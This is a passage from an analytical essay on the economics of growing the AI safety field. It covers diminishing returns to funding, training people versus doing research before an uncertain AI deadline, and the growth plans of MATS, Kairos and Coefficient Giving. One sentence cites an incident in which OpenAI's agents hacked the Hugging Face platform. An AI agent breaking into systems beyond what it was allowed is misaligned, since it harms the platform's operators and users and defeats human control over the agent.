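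At that ratio, the budget pays for about 31 small groups or 10 large ones. The small groups need 21 more leaders, who may be less able than the first ten. That would change the result only if they were much less able, since the two plans would produce the same number of papers if each additional leader brought 2.5 papers instead of 10.1. But if the field has only ten people who can lead a group, the funder can't choose the small groups.

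Equipment costs favour large groups, because each new group may need its own equipment. If every group has fixed costs of about three times its leader's salary, the two plans produce the same number of papers at a cost ratio of 0.75. Compute for large experiments could easily cost that much, so small groups suit theoretical work better than training large models. Cook and colleagues also note that some research may be possible only in large groups.

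Funders have tried to limit large groups before. Jeremy Berg, a former director at the US National Institutes of Health, found that the number of papers a laboratory published and their typical journal impact rose with its funding up to about $750,000 a year, then declined. In response, the agency gave extra review to grant applications from well-funded laboratories. Cook and colleagues point out that Berg presented no statistical evidence for the peak, so a strict cap at that level could have stopped some laboratories from growing while growth was still useful.

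### Training people before a deadline

A new researcher can contribute for decades, but much AI safety work is useful only if it is finished before AI systems become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In a 2014 essay, Ord recommended recruiting and training people early and leaving most research on specific risks until later. People can't see far ahead, so early research may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it in 2014 instead of later, while work that helped the field grow could be worth ten times as much. He thought some early research was still useful because it attracts academics and shows whether a risk is credible.

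Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, calculated the value of a recruit to a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring its growth forward by a day. The movement then gets one more day of work at its final size and one fewer at its current size, a gain of 90,000 person-days, or about 25 years per recruit.

This calculation assumes a β of 1. If β is 0.75, the recruit is worth about 13 years of today's average output per person, and if β is 0.2, less than two years. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the article left out coordination costs and diminishing returns. The best community for some problems may therefore be a small group of people who are especially well placed to contribute.

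The 25 years also include work that may come too late. If the movement keeps adding ten people a day, it will take almost 25 years to reach its final size. If the deadline is two years away, a recruit is worth only about two years of work. Cotton-Barratt adds that recruiting matters less when outside events drive a movement's growth. Outside events may be driving growth in AI safety. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says many people cite recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

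A simple example shows how much the deadline matters. An experienced researcher can spend the next year on research, which produces one unit of work, or on recruiting and teaching. Teaching brings in two people who would otherwise have done something unrelated, and each produces half a unit a year once trained. The table gives the total work before the deadline:

| Deadline | Research now | Training that takes one year | Training that takes three years |
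|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 years | 1 | 14 | 12 |

Falling returns reduce the advantage of training but don't remove it. In a field that grows 25% a year, the 14 units shrink to about 9 if β is 0.75 and about 5 if β is 0.2, because each person adds less as the field gets larger.

The advantage depends more on whether the recruits would have joined anyway. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or were likely to work, on global catastrophic risks. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team at Coefficient was funding. This suggests that such programmes affect careers, but people can't know what they would have done without them. The survey also left out people who took part in a programme and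 then did something else.

Training may now take less time than it used to. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. If training took seven months in the example above, it would produce 1.4 units before a two-year deadline, compared with 1 for research. However, Kairos's estimates cover only roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of those in Pathfinder, its programme for university groups. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university. Participants may therefore be starting sooner but with less knowledge.

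Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. In Ord's example, a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that it comes too late.

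Suppose deadlines of two, five and fifteen years are equally likely. Three-year training then produces 4.7 units on average, compared with 1 for research, even though it produces nothing by the two-year deadline. But work may be more valuable if the deadline is close, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Kidd also thinks AI may be more dangerous the sooner it arrives. In this example, research is better if a unit of work is worth more than 12 times as much with a two-year deadline as with a longer one. A field that does some of both is protected whether the deadline is close or distant, and Kidd describes MATS as taking such a portfolio approach.

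### The costs of growing fast

Fast growth could lower standards, and people disagree about whether this has happened at MATS. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic said that the typical participant had got worse over the last few programmes and that half couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones.

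The critic and Kidd may be measuring different things, since Kidd agrees that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. The fall in MATS's acceptance rate, from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, doesn't show that participants improved. If 100 strong and 200 weak candidates apply for 100 places, a perfect selection process accepts the 100 strong ones, or 33% of applicants. Another 2,000 weak candidates would lower the rate to 4.3% without changing who gets in.

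Kidd argues that programmes can keep their standards high, that funders can slow growth if necessary, and that a larger field would achieve more even if the average researcher were less able. The last claim holds only if newcomers don't take too much of their colleagues' time. Suppose a field has 600 researchers who each produce two results a year, and it adds 60 who each produce one. Average output falls from 2 to 1.91, but the total rises from 1,200 to 1,260. If helping the newcomers reduces the original researchers' output by more than 5%, the total falls below 1,200.

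Selecting and teaching people takes a lot of time. If someone spends ten minutes on each of SPAR's 6,000 applications, that is 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. Kairos expects to accept over 500 people in the same round. If each needs an hour of a mentor's time every week for three months, mentors will spend about 6,500 hours in total. Kairos has started to automate much of its screening, but that doesn't reduce the mentors' work.

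Newcomers also need time to learn the field before they can teach others. In a field that doubles every year, at least half the members joined within the past year.

Some recruits may even make the problem worse. Another commenter helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was leading one to quit an unrelated job and help make OpenAI's models more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Bergal makes the same judgement about recruitment work as a whole, but accepts that it can misrepresent ideas, put off people who would have been sympathetic, and give influence to people who harm the field.

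A bad reputation can do more harm than it first seems to. Cotton-Barratt imagines a controversial campaign that brings 300 people into a movement of 10,000 but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. That 1% is only 100 people at the movement's current size, but 10,000 if it would eventually have had a million members. Over 20 years at full size, the movement would lose more than twice as much work as the campaign added.

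### Recruits who don't publish

Paper counts also miss some of the benefits of growth, because many recruits go into jobs where they don't publish. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, and 40 of them become researchers who each write one paper a year. The next year it trains 200 people, and 50 become researchers, while most of the others advise governments or help AI companies test their models. Papers rise from 40 to 50, which gives a β of 0.32, although the programme may have been just as useful per person.

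The number of people in such jobs has grown. In the 2025 field analysis, McAleese found over 300 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. Ord says governments are eager to employ people from this field, which barely existed ten years ago. Kairos found about 80 past participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety or policy organisations, and believes it played the main role in many of them getting there. But a person's job title doesn't show whether they changed what a company or government did, or whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job.

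Other recruits raise researchers' output without doing research. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), Kairos argues that the field lacks competent generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and founders. If Kairos is right, a funder who pays only for researchers may see falling returns because nobody has time to run the researchers' organisations. The field could then get more research by hiring fewer researchers and more generalists.

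### How fast funders and training programmes plan to grow

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for increasing its AI safety grants so quickly. Many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may soon reach the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient considers money they receive today more valuable than money in two years. Suppose an organisation of ten people can at most double every year. If it gets funding now, it can have 40 people when new donors arrive in two years, instead of ten. The risk is that the donations never come and the organisation has to shrink.

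Coefficient also thinks early investments compound. It mainly funded training and young research centres when it entered the field in 2015, because the field was so small, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). It now wants its strongest grantees to grow much faster, but it doesn't think every organisation should grow and expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. It intends to increase its giving for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing. That policy depends on what the next grant would achieve, so it is compatible with any value of β.

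Coefficient says its own staff time is now the main limit on what it can achieve. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. A sceptical commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately. Coefficient replied that some organisations want money from other funders, some would use it in ways that fall below Coefficient's required return, and some are waiting for staff to investigate them. Hiring grantmakers would help only the last group. Coefficient also can't hire many junior grantmakers until it has more experienced managers, so it has the same shortage of senior people as the research organisations it funds.

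Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient to fund two years of work. It grew from three people in January 2026 to 12, and plans to have 18 by the end of the year. Besides the faster training and the rise in applications, it cites a shortage of generalists and an increase in available funding. Kairos calls its new projects bets and says it will change them if its assumptions prove wrong.

Kidd has the most ambitious target, and discusses what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Kidd reports that applications to be a MATS mentor rise by 50% a year, but the number of researchers in the field rises by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be six times larger after eight years. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and a hundredfold would take 78%. A tenfold increase in researchers would multiply output by 1.6 if β is 0.2, by 5.6 if it is 0.75, and by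 12.6 if it is 1.1.

Supervision may limit growth before money does. In the earlier supervision example, the field could grow by at most 41% a year, or about sixteenfold in eight years. If juniors could become good supervisors in two years instead of four, the field could double every year.
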